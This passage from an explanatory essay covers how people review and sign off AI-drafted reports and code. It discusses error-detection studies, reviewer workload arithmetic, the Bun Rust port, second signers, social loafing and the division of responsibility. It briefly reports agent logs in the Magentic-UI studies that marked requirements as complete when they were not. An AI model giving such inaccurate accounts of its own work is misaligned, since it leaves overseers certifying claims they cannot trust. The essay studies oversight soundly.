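*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scientist and the team of AI agents he or she directed caught one another's errors during three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The researchers kept every message and later used AI models to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

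The agent that led the team introduced 45% to 61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. Corrections in which the scientist caught another participant's error made up 18% of all corrections in the first experiment, 8% in the second and 18% in the third. For the lead agent, the figures were 18%, 25% and 22%. Most corrections involved at least two participants.

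The scientist and the agents tended to catch different mistakes. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the code. A signer who read only the log would have seen the confirmed setting and not checked further. The agents caught the scientist giving the wrong data folder and a number that was off by a factor of ten.

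These figures can't give a detection rate, because the record contains only errors that somebody caught. They also describe a single scientist, who may be unusually good or bad at spotting problems.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show that people would have used the evidence. But it suggests that a reviewer with time for only part of a log should start with the early decisions rather than the ending.

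### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The people in these experiments encountered errors often.

| Task | How often the AI output was wrong | How often people handled the wrong output correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 drafts | About 25–35% |
| Mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 suggestions, after 10 correct ones | 20–46% |
| Agents' answers in the third study | Half | 54% |

Errors are usually much rarer in real drafts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues studied AI summaries of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in these summaries contained hallucinations and that the summaries omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. In a 2024 study, Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, found that 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients would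 be unsafe if doctors left them unedited.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues, who were interested in searches like those done by airport baggage screeners and radiologists, reported that people searching images for a target missed it more often when it seldom appeared. A reader who hasn't found an error all month may likewise stop looking sooner, although reading a report differs from scanning a suitcase.

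Following up a suspicion also becomes less rewarding when false claims are rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 claims and is suspicious of 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. If 100 of the claims are false, the reviewer has 80 justified suspicions and 90 mistaken ones, so about 47% are justified. If only 10 are false, the reviewer has 8 justified suspicions and 99 mistaken ones, so about 7% are justified. After looking up a dozen suspicious claims and finding no errors, many people would start ignoring their suspicions.

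Experiments may overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary work. Participants usually met more errors than they would on the job, and in the last two agent studies the researchers asked them to judge whether each answer was correct. On the other hand, a doctor who knows the patient has information that no participant in a simulation has.

As models improve, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors may still escape. In the illustrative example from the start, 50 of 1,000 documents contained an error and the reviewer caught 10 of them, so 40 escaped. Suppose a better model makes only 10 errors and the reviewer, who has grown complacent, catches just one. Then only 9 escape, but the improvement comes from the model, since the reviewer now removes one error instead of ten. A fall in complaints would therefore be poor evidence that signers are checking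 carefully.

The errors that remain may also be harder for people to recognise. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and spotting deception. In the main comparison, the model answered 68.9% correctly, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, which is less than a third of the model's errors.

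The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had reported low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from questions where the model's suggestions were correct, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. The participants were members of the public, and a specialist should do better in their own field.

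### A review procedure

A reviewer who reads every line of a long draft with the same mild attention is likely to miss rare errors. It seems better to concentrate on the claims that matter and to check them in a way that doesn't depend on the draft looking suspicious. A sensible order is:

1. List the claims that matter.
2. Check their sources before reading the argument.
3. Form an independent answer where possible.
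4. Look for omissions.
5. Record what was not checked.

None of the studies above tested this procedure as a whole, though some tested aids for parts of it. The broader evidence on hallucinations in medicine is also thin. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of ways to detect and reduce them, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

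### Listing the claims that matter

A claim matters if the report's advice would change, or someone could come to harm, if it were false. For the bus report, the list might include current passenger numbers, the cost of each route, the forecasts and any legal duty to keep a service running. Holt can find most of these in the summary and tables, without reading the chapters that argue for closure. Twenty claims may be enough for a report of several hundred sentences.

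Xu and colleagues tested something similar by having GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into smaller ones. People answered the smaller questions on which the model had reported low confidence, and the model combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on a reading comprehension test and by 10 on a fact-finding test, but it did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the smaller questions in those three tests were about the content of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A list produced by software can likewise leave out the question that matters most, so Holt should write the list herself or at least add to the software's.

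She also shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence to decide what to check. In the same study, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

Highlighting may help a signer decide where to look. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Participants used generative AI to write executive summaries of company profiles, and a tool coloured parts of the output. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information, and orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the output showed what the prompt included but the output left out.

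The researchers randomly gave participants all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds or none. Those with two kinds checked the text more carefully for errors and omissions than those with none, and didn't take much longer. The researchers judged two kinds the best balance of accuracy and speed. Stackpole gives no figures for the size of the effect. Participants with highlighting were no more likely to say it had made them more accurate, which the lead researcher, Renée Gosline, interprets as overconfidence.

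A tool like this mainly raises the examination rate, because it directs the reader to particular sentences. But a reader who checks only the orange passages will miss every false statement the tool didn't colour. Holt's own list gives her a reason to check some of the uncoloured text too.

### Checking sources before the argument

Holt should open the source for each claim on her list before she reads the chapter that uses it. If she reads the chapter first, she will know what the source is supposed to show and may be too quick to find it there. The participants who accepted an agent's wrong answer because its steps looked reasonable made a similar mistake. None of these studies varied the reading order, so this advice is based only on reasoning.

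Ashoo divides the check of an AI-generated medical answer into three parts: whether the sources exist and contain the claim, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first part would have caught the invented book in Deloitte's welfare report. The other two take much longer, and a paralegal or a search tool can't always do them. Ashoo cites an evaluation of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote. A reviewer who only confirms that the references are real would miss many of the unsupported statements.

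Making the work easy to check also helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations of the system's decisions don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is another reason to give Holt the cited passages, which would probably help her more than another paragraph of explanation from the model.

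A second opinion from other models can show which recommendations need the most scrutiny. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, the same proportion as in the team's earlier trial.

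Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test for comparing models. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light, which the researchers based on the average judgment of three other language models from different families. The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

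This trial is the most direct evidence that an aid can help experts deal with wrong AI advice, though the true effect could be quite small. The researchers call the treatment a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information about whether each recommendation was right. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from that information and how much came from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

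The other models may also do worse outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, but other models may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. A green rating on a shared mistake could make a signer more confident in it. Holt could use the ratings to decide which claims to check first, but she should still check the important claims rated green.

### Forming an independent answer

Holt could make her own rough estimate of the savings from closing two routes before reading the draft's. Suppose the bus company's accounts suggest that the routes cost about £300,000 a year each, and the draft puts the total saving at £1.1 million. She could see that the difference needs explaining without knowing which figure is right. The draft may have counted as savings the cost of a depot that will stay open anyway.

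The method also catches errors that look ordinary, like the university merger costs that Deloitte added up wrongly. The scientist in the X-ray experiments did much the same by comparing the spacing of the plotted measurements with what it should have been.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a clinician and a model should each record a preliminary judgment before the clinician shares a possible diagnosis. The third study of Magentic-UI offers only limited evidence on this. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the agent's task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may explain why the two displays led to similar accuracy. Participants still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they had only about five minutes per task.

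An independent answer can create its own bias. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it. Holt might do the same with her £600,000. A rough range will be easier to give up than an exact figure. If her answer differs from the draft's, she should go back to the accounts rather than assume the draft is wrong.

For some claims, such as the engineering estimates in chapter 5, the signer can't form an independent answer, and a guess would only give her false confidence.

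### Looking for omissions

O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions may be harder to identify than false sentences because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In the medical notes they discuss, 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm. That is about 6.5 harmful hallucinations per 1,000 sentences of notes and 5.8 harmful omissions per 1,000 sentences of transcript. Transcripts are usually longer than the notes that summarise them, so harmful omissions may well be more common than harmful hallucinations.

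AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar weakness. C4TBH describes a study by Dartmouth researchers, who analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and tested drafts from several AI models. The drafts often left out relevant follow-up questions. A doctor who checks such a draft sentence by sentence could correct every error and still miss a question it should have included, such as whether the patient has a fever.

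Holt can prepare for this by listing what the report should contain before she reads it closely, starting with the client's brief. If the client asked how closures would affect disabled passengers and the draft never mentions them, she will notice the unticked item. The brief won't cover everything, so she could also ask someone who knows the field what they would expect to see.

The blue text in the MIT and Accenture experiment automates part of this comparison, but it can only show what the output omitted from the prompt, so it wouldn't reveal that the prompt left out the disabled passengers.

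Unstated assumptions are another kind of omission. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents could get different prices, and only two participants noticed. Participants in the later study praised the displays that listed the agent's assumptions, and some used the lists to find errors. A signer can ask whoever prepared the draft for a similar list. Holt might learn that the passenger forecast assumes petrol prices will stay the same until 2035.

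### Recording what was not checked

Holt's sign-off already has a paragraph on what nobody checked. It will be more accurate if she records what she checks as she works, because people can overestimate how thorough they were. In the second study of Magentic-UI, several participants believed they had checked everything but had missed information.

The display in the third study marked each requirement as completed, contradicted or unknown, and a signer's record could use similar categories. An entry such as "I looked for the 2020 ticket records and couldn't find them" helps the next reader more than a blank space, and means something quite different from "I didn't look". One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested confidence that the agent didn't deserve.

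Holt should fill in the record herself. In the Magentic-UI studies, the display showed a tick whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as complete, even if the log was wrong. A signer who copies such ticks into a sign-off is certifying only the agent's own report of its work.

None of these studies tested whether recording gaps leads people to catch more errors. Having to record a gap may lead some signers to close it out of embarrassment. But recording the gap isn't enough for a claim on Holt's first list. If the case for closing the two routes depends on the 2020 passenger counts, she shouldn't sign yet.

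## Setting the workload and the number of signers

Anna Holt can follow the review procedure for one bus report. Whether she can follow it every week depends on how many reports she gets, and a simple calculation shows when her signature can no longer mean that she read them:

**hours needed = number of reports × pages per report × time per page**

Suppose she gets 20 AI-drafted reports a week, each 50 pages long. At three minutes a page, reading them takes 50 hours, which is already more than a normal working week. If each report cites 58 works, as the bus report does, and each work takes ten minutes to find and check, the references add about 193 hours. At the speed Tate and Yang estimate, one person with an AI system could produce all 20 drafts in five to ten hours.

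Holt also has other work. If she can spend 15 hours a week on review, she can read six of the reports at three minutes a page. If she signs all 20 anyway, she has either left 14 unread or averaged 54 seconds a page. Leaving 14 unread gives her an examination rate of 30%, assuming the errors are spread evenly. If she recognises half of the errors she examines, she catches 15% of all the errors, instead of the 50% she would catch by reading all 20 reports at three minutes a page. Skimming everything would put more of the errors in front of her, but she would recognise a smaller share of them.

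She could refuse to sign anything she hasn't read. The backlog of unsigned reports would then grow by 14 a week, and her manager would probably notice it long before anyone noticed an invented reference.

Three minutes a page is only an assumption, so an organisation doing this calculation from its own records should time a few careful reviews first. A signer who knows the subject well may need two minutes a page, which still adds up to 33 hours. The calculation can rule out that a signer read everything, but it can't confirm it.

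### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger mismatch between writing and reading. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 AI agents at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. He merged the new version into the project's main code after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model he used, so he is not a neutral source.

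In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, and developers who did so found more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines takes about 2,700 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks, and the reader could still miss nearly half of the defects.

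Even this understates the job, because the port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to take six and a half hours to read.

Reading even the old number of lines in eleven days (264 hours) would have meant about 2,000 lines an hour without sleep. A case study of code review in CM Crossroads puts the upper limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concludes that above 1,000 the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. A translation may be quicker to check than new code, since the reader can compare it with the original, but no plausible reading speed would be fast enough.

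Sumner says he read a lot of the code alongside the original, and he relied on other checks for the rest.

| What Sumner relied on | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| About 60,000 existing tests | Changes in behaviour that somebody had written a test for | Changes in any other behaviour |
| Two AI reviewers for every change | Code that looked wrong or didn't match the original | Mistakes that the same model tends to make and overlook |
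| Rust's compiler, which rejects some faulty code | Many errors in handling memory | Errors of logic, and memory errors in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe" |
| His own reading | Problems in the code he read and in the AI reviewers' work | Problems elsewhere |

The tests were the most important of these. They were written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions of Bun. Sumner merged the port only after all of them passed on six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped. The AI reviewers saw only the proposed change, without the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and released a preview version before the official one.

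Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and then broke, and says the team fixed them all. There may be others that nobody has found. In one of the known cases, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers testing it but failed for some users. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

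Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for the new code. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out badly with Sumner, but he has a point, since the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version and the tests had presumably missed most of them. However, a port only has to behave like the original, so tests that missed old bugs can still catch many of the differences the port introduces.

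The port also seems to work in practice. Willison (2026) found filenames from the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code was already using it. Sumner says startup got slightly faster but otherwise barely anyone noticed the change. Heavy use exposes crashes quickly, but users suffer those crashes.

Releasing work that no person has read in full can therefore be reasonable, as long as the sign-off doesn't imply that someone has. Sumner could truthfully sign a statement that he had read part of the code, that AI reviewers had checked every change and that all the tests had passed. Holt has far fewer automated checks for the bus report. Software can add up its tables and look for its references in a catalogue, but she can't test it by running it, as Sumner can with code.

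### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company as its reviewers' workload grew. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally has to approve.

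The company reached the target in April 2026, ten months later. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
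| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had about 310. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept reading as carefully as before, their comments would probably have increased with the volume. However, sound code may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code.

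*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations working on AI. It found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and that the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents could explain it.

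*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. This is worrying because the developers least familiar with a project probably need review the most.

AI-written code can take more work to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. At their company, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. A plan that assumes AI drafts take no longer to review than human ones may be too optimistic.

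### What flat revert rates can show

Quality did not obviously collapse at this company with fewer human reviews. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

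These results are fairly good evidence against a sudden disaster, because developers would have undone a lot of the new code if half of it had stopped customers from logging in. The results might also mean that the AI reviewers caught many of the faults that people used to catch, or that the old human reviews had not caught many serious faults.

But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody finds it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers find and revert half of them, making 20 reverts. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 and developers find and revert only a quarter, they still make 20 reverts, but the faults left in the product rise from 20 to 60. Developers who have read less of the code may well be slower to find its faults.

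A constant rate can also hide a growing number of faults, and the number is what affects customers. If 2% of changes need undoing, 1,000 changes lead to 20 reverts and 3,100 lead to 62. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8.

The merge rate is weaker evidence because it mostly measures how readily reviewers approve changes. It would be 100% if reviewers approved every change. Neither rate detects code that works today but that nobody will understand when it needs changing next year. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss security and service incidents, many defects and maintenance problems, so they can't rule out a gradual decline.

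### The reviewer's share of the work

Tate and Yang describe a similar change in office work. The writer of a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. With generative AI, they say, the writer does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. They also report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. This is panel testimony from Wellington, so the percentages are best read as impressions, not measurements.

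Even if the percentages are right, they don't show that each report takes a reviewer longer. Suppose a report used to take 32 hours to write and 8 to review. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20% to 80%, though the review still takes 8 hours. A backlog builds when the writer uses the 30 hours saved to produce 15 more reports, each of which needs 8 hours of review. An organisation that wants the time savings without the backlog has to limit how many reports its writers send for review, or pay for more reviewing.

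### Whether a second signer helps

A common response to doubtful review is to ask for another signature. If two reviewers each miss 80% of the errors, slightly better than the junior clinicians in the GPT-4o study, and their misses are independent, the share that escapes both is:

**0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%**

Two reviewers are independent if knowing which errors one missed doesn't help you predict which ones the other missed. Reviewers are seldom independent in practice. Two transport analysts may both lack the training to judge an engineering estimate, and both may find the same invented title plausible. Each may also work less carefully because they expect the other to catch what they miss.

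The examples below are invented and start with 100 errors.

| Reviewers | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 20 | 80 |
| Two who each catch 20, with no overlap | 60 |
| Two who each catch 20, independently | 64 |
| Two who each catch 20, but cannot recognise the same 75 | 76 |
| Two who rely on each other, so that each catches only 10, independently | 81 |

In the fourth row, each reviewer catches 20 of the 25 errors they can recognise. Together they miss only one of those 25, but the other 75 get through no matter how many similar colleagues sign. In the last row, two signers let through slightly more errors than one working alone.

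A second signer also uses time that could go to other documents. Suppose Holt and a colleague each have time to read six of the 20 reports, each report contains one error, and each reader catches 20% of the errors. If both read the same six reports, they catch about 2.2 errors on average, assuming each reader's chance of catching an error is independent of the other's. If they read 12 different reports, they catch 2.4. When most of the work goes unread, the second person should usually read something new. A second reading makes more sense for a report where one mistake could do more harm than all the others together.

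### Social loafing

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to clap and shout, and found that they put in considerably less effort in groups. Poor coordination explained only part of the drop in noise per person. In 1981 the same researchers reported that making each person's output identifiable reduced the loafing.

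Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, summarise a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, which suggests that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague performs well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. At least the last two conditions apply to a second signer who repeats a competent colleague's check.

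This is one of the better arguments for naming signers individually. If Holt and Reyes both sign under "Reviewed by", readers can't tell what each of them contributed. Holt's model statement avoids this by listing their checks separately. The comparison with shouting is limited, though, because loudness is easy to measure and a name on a report doesn't show how attentively the signer read it.

Double checking, which has also been studied in experiments, is closer to signing off. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less and then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

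In their own experiment, Cymek and colleagues replaced the first person with a robot. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering, using a mouse to uncover a small area at a time. About half worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked, supposedly by a robot arm. The arm only simulated an inspection, and the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80.

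Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching and, in the first three quarters of the experiment, uncovered around 90% of each image. Both groups said they felt responsible for the task. In the detection formula, the examination rate was therefore about the same for both groups, but working after the robot seems to have lowered the recognition rate from about 85% to 66%. This problem would not show up in a log of whether a signer scrolled through every page.

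The evidence is only suggestive. The comparison rests on five defects and a small group of students, and the difference appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues cite, people filling gift bags with cotton balls showed no drop in performance when they worked with a robot. AI's effect on loafing also varied in *Idle Minds*, a set of experiments on teams of people and AI.

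Students working with the robot still missed far fewer defects than students working alone, provided they left its correct marks in place. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the possible loafing raised the average number that escaped both checks from 0.8 to 1.7. Students working alone missed about 20%, or 19 defects. Loafing is more dangerous when the first check is poor and the second signer believes it is good.

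If an organisation uses two signers for the same work, the second should start without seeing the first one's ticks or comments. They can compare notes afterwards. Reviewing separately doesn't remove blind spots they share, so it also helps to choose people with different training.

### Fitting the signatures to the hours

Holt can't do 50 hours of reading in 15 hours. Her employer can ask for less, choose what she reads, divide the reading among more people, or admit that some reports go out unread.

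The employer could ask for fewer or shorter reports. In 15 hours, Holt can read six reports of 50 pages or 20 of 15 pages. Shorter reports may be the easier change, because a writer with an AI system can produce 50 pages almost as easily as 15 and has little reason to stop at 15. The employer could also charge each department for the review hours its drafts use. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly advises firms not to promise large discounts for AI-assisted work before counting the cost of human oversight.

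**Sampling by risk.** The Mondaq commentary also recommends concentrating people on the output with the highest risk. Holt could spend ten hours reading the four riskiest reports in full and five hours on two chosen at random from the other 16. If the four risky reports contain 60% of the serious errors, her examination rate is:

**0.60 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 0.65, or 65%**

If she spread her time without regard to risk, she would catch 30% of the errors. Focusing on the four reports she thinks are riskiest improves on that only if they contain more than their 20% share of the errors. The two reports chosen at random may show her that her guesses about risk are wrong. Her sign-off for the other 14 has to say that nobody read them.

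Software can take over some of the easier checks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends checking for each kind of error with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. A spreadsheet can recalculate the cost tables in every report, leaving Holt more time for the forecasts.

**A separate scope for each signer.** An engineer could sign for chapter 5 of the bus report, Reyes for the forecasts and Holt for the rest. Each person reads fewer pages and can recognise errors the others can't. This is the best use of a second signer, though it can leave gaps. Holt may assume the engineer checked the fuel prices behind the estimates, while the engineer assumes they came from Holt. Someone needs to list every part of the report, including figures that one chapter borrows from another, and put a signer's name beside each.

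**An organisation can release work as unreviewed.** A label such as "A language model wrote this report and nobody has read it in full" is better than a signature that implies someone has read it. It suits internal notes and early drafts, whose readers can decide how far to trust them. But those readers then have to do the checking. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint about the hidden costs of generative AI, argues that organisations should count the time recipients spend checking and correcting such work, as well as the time its producers save. A 50-page report takes Holt two and a half hours to read once. If ten colleagues each spend half an hour checking it, they spend five hours in total, twice as long as Holt, and they may all check the same table.

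The label is a poor choice when a client will use the report to decide whether to close two bus routes. In that case, the employer should reduce the number of other reports the signer handles.

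## Dividing responsibility among people, organisations and AI systems

Suppose Anna Holt signs the bus report, and after it goes out a passenger group discovers that the savings are wrong. A colleague wrote the prompt, Holt's employer gave her 20 reports that week, and a software company trained the model that made the mistake. What each should answer for depends on what they could control, what they could know, whether they could correct the error, and whether any penalty would affect them.

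| Party | Can control | Can know | Can repair | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompter | The request and the material supplied | Which passages the software wrote | The prompt, by running it again | Discipline at work |
| Curator | Which outputs appear, and in what order | What they left out | The selection | Discipline, loss of readers' trust |
| Reviewer | What to check, and how | Which claims they checked | Errors they recognise | Discipline for skipped checks |
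| Signer | Whether to release the work, given the authority | What they read and what colleagues tell them | The release, by delaying or withdrawing it | Loss of reputation, job or licence |
| Employer | Staff, deadlines, workload, choice of software | How much each signer has to read, and past errors | The procedure, and the client's loss | Damages, refunds, lost contracts |
| Developer | The model's training, its interface, the warnings | How the model fails across many users | The model | Lost customers, and damages or fines where the law allows |
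| AI system | The text, within limits that others set | What its training, prompt and sources contain | The text, if somebody asks | None that works as it would on a person |

One person may fill several of these roles. In a small firm, Holt might write the prompt, pick the best draft, check it and sign it.

The party that knows most about an error often can't prevent the next one. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into layers. A radiologist such as Holt corrects each AI-generated report as it arrives, a system designer reviews many cases over time and retrains the software, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Holt sees one report at a time, so she can't tell that the software has made the same mistake in six others. Her employer can detect the repeated mistake only if it collects signers' corrections.

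### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame for harm a machine causes. People normally deserve blame for a result only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually meet both conditions. But if a machine's behaviour comes from learning, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, and its user may be unable to control it.

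The usual reply is that people still choose to deploy the machine. Nobody at Deloitte could have predicted that the software would invent a particular book, but the firm knew that such tools make mistakes, since it had trained its staff to check the tools' output against the sources. Because it knew what kind of error to expect, opening the references was a reasonable precaution.

This reply is convincing for familiar errors in a draft that waits for approval, but less so for a new kind of error, or for an agent that takes hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. It also has less bearing on the signer than it may seem to, because whoever decided to use the software answers for that decision, and in most organisations that isn't the signer. Holt didn't buy the language model and may not be allowed to refuse its drafts.

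### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which people find someone to blame but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

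Sign-offs could easily create such a zone. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Holt doesn't understand chapter 5 well enough to recognise its problems, and if her head of department has already promised the report for Friday, she may not have enough control to act on problems she finds in the other chapters.

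An employer can also weaken the judgment it relies on. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. This reliance made them less able to notice even obvious errors when the system later made mistakes. The article is an opinion piece without figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, a signer who approves AI drafts every day may become worse at reviewing them while keeping the same formal responsibility.

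But people can use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. The barrister in *Ayinde* had to look up five cases, which a lawyer with a database can do in minutes, so the court was not making her a scapegoat for a machine she couldn't control. The paralegal whose name was on the misleading letter came much closer to being a scapegoat.

It is fair to judge a signer by whether they could have prevented the error with the time, sources and authority they had. If Holt had 54 seconds a page, she probably couldn't have found the wrong savings, but she could still have declined to write that she had checked them. She is therefore responsible for a false statement about her checking, and her employer for a workload that made checking impossible. If refusing to sign would have cost her the job, her share of the blame is smaller still.

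### Whether one person should answer for everything

Some organisations want a single person who is fully answerable, because each person tends to take less responsibility when many share it. The experiments on social loafing and the failed handover in *Del Biaggio* give this view some support. One answerable person has a reason to notice such gaps, and a client with a complaint knows whom to call.

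One person rarely understands a whole report, and colleagues may take less care if the named signer will get the blame. An employer that wants a scapegoat can also name somebody junior and leave the deadlines as they are.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating blame like compensation, although blame has no fixed total to divide. If the client loses £100,000, the compensation should add up to £100,000, so the developer pays less if the employer pays more. But if two colleagues each promise to lock the office and both forget, each is fully to blame for breaking their promise. In the same way, Holt can be fully answerable for releasing the report and her employer fully answerable for giving her 20 of them.

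It therefore seems best to name one person for each decision instead of one person for everything. The employer would give each signer a separate scope and name a manager who is responsible for the workload. This keeps the main advantage of a single signer, which is that nobody can assume someone else made the decision. It takes more paperwork and would be excessive for a two-page memo.

### How people assign blame in practice

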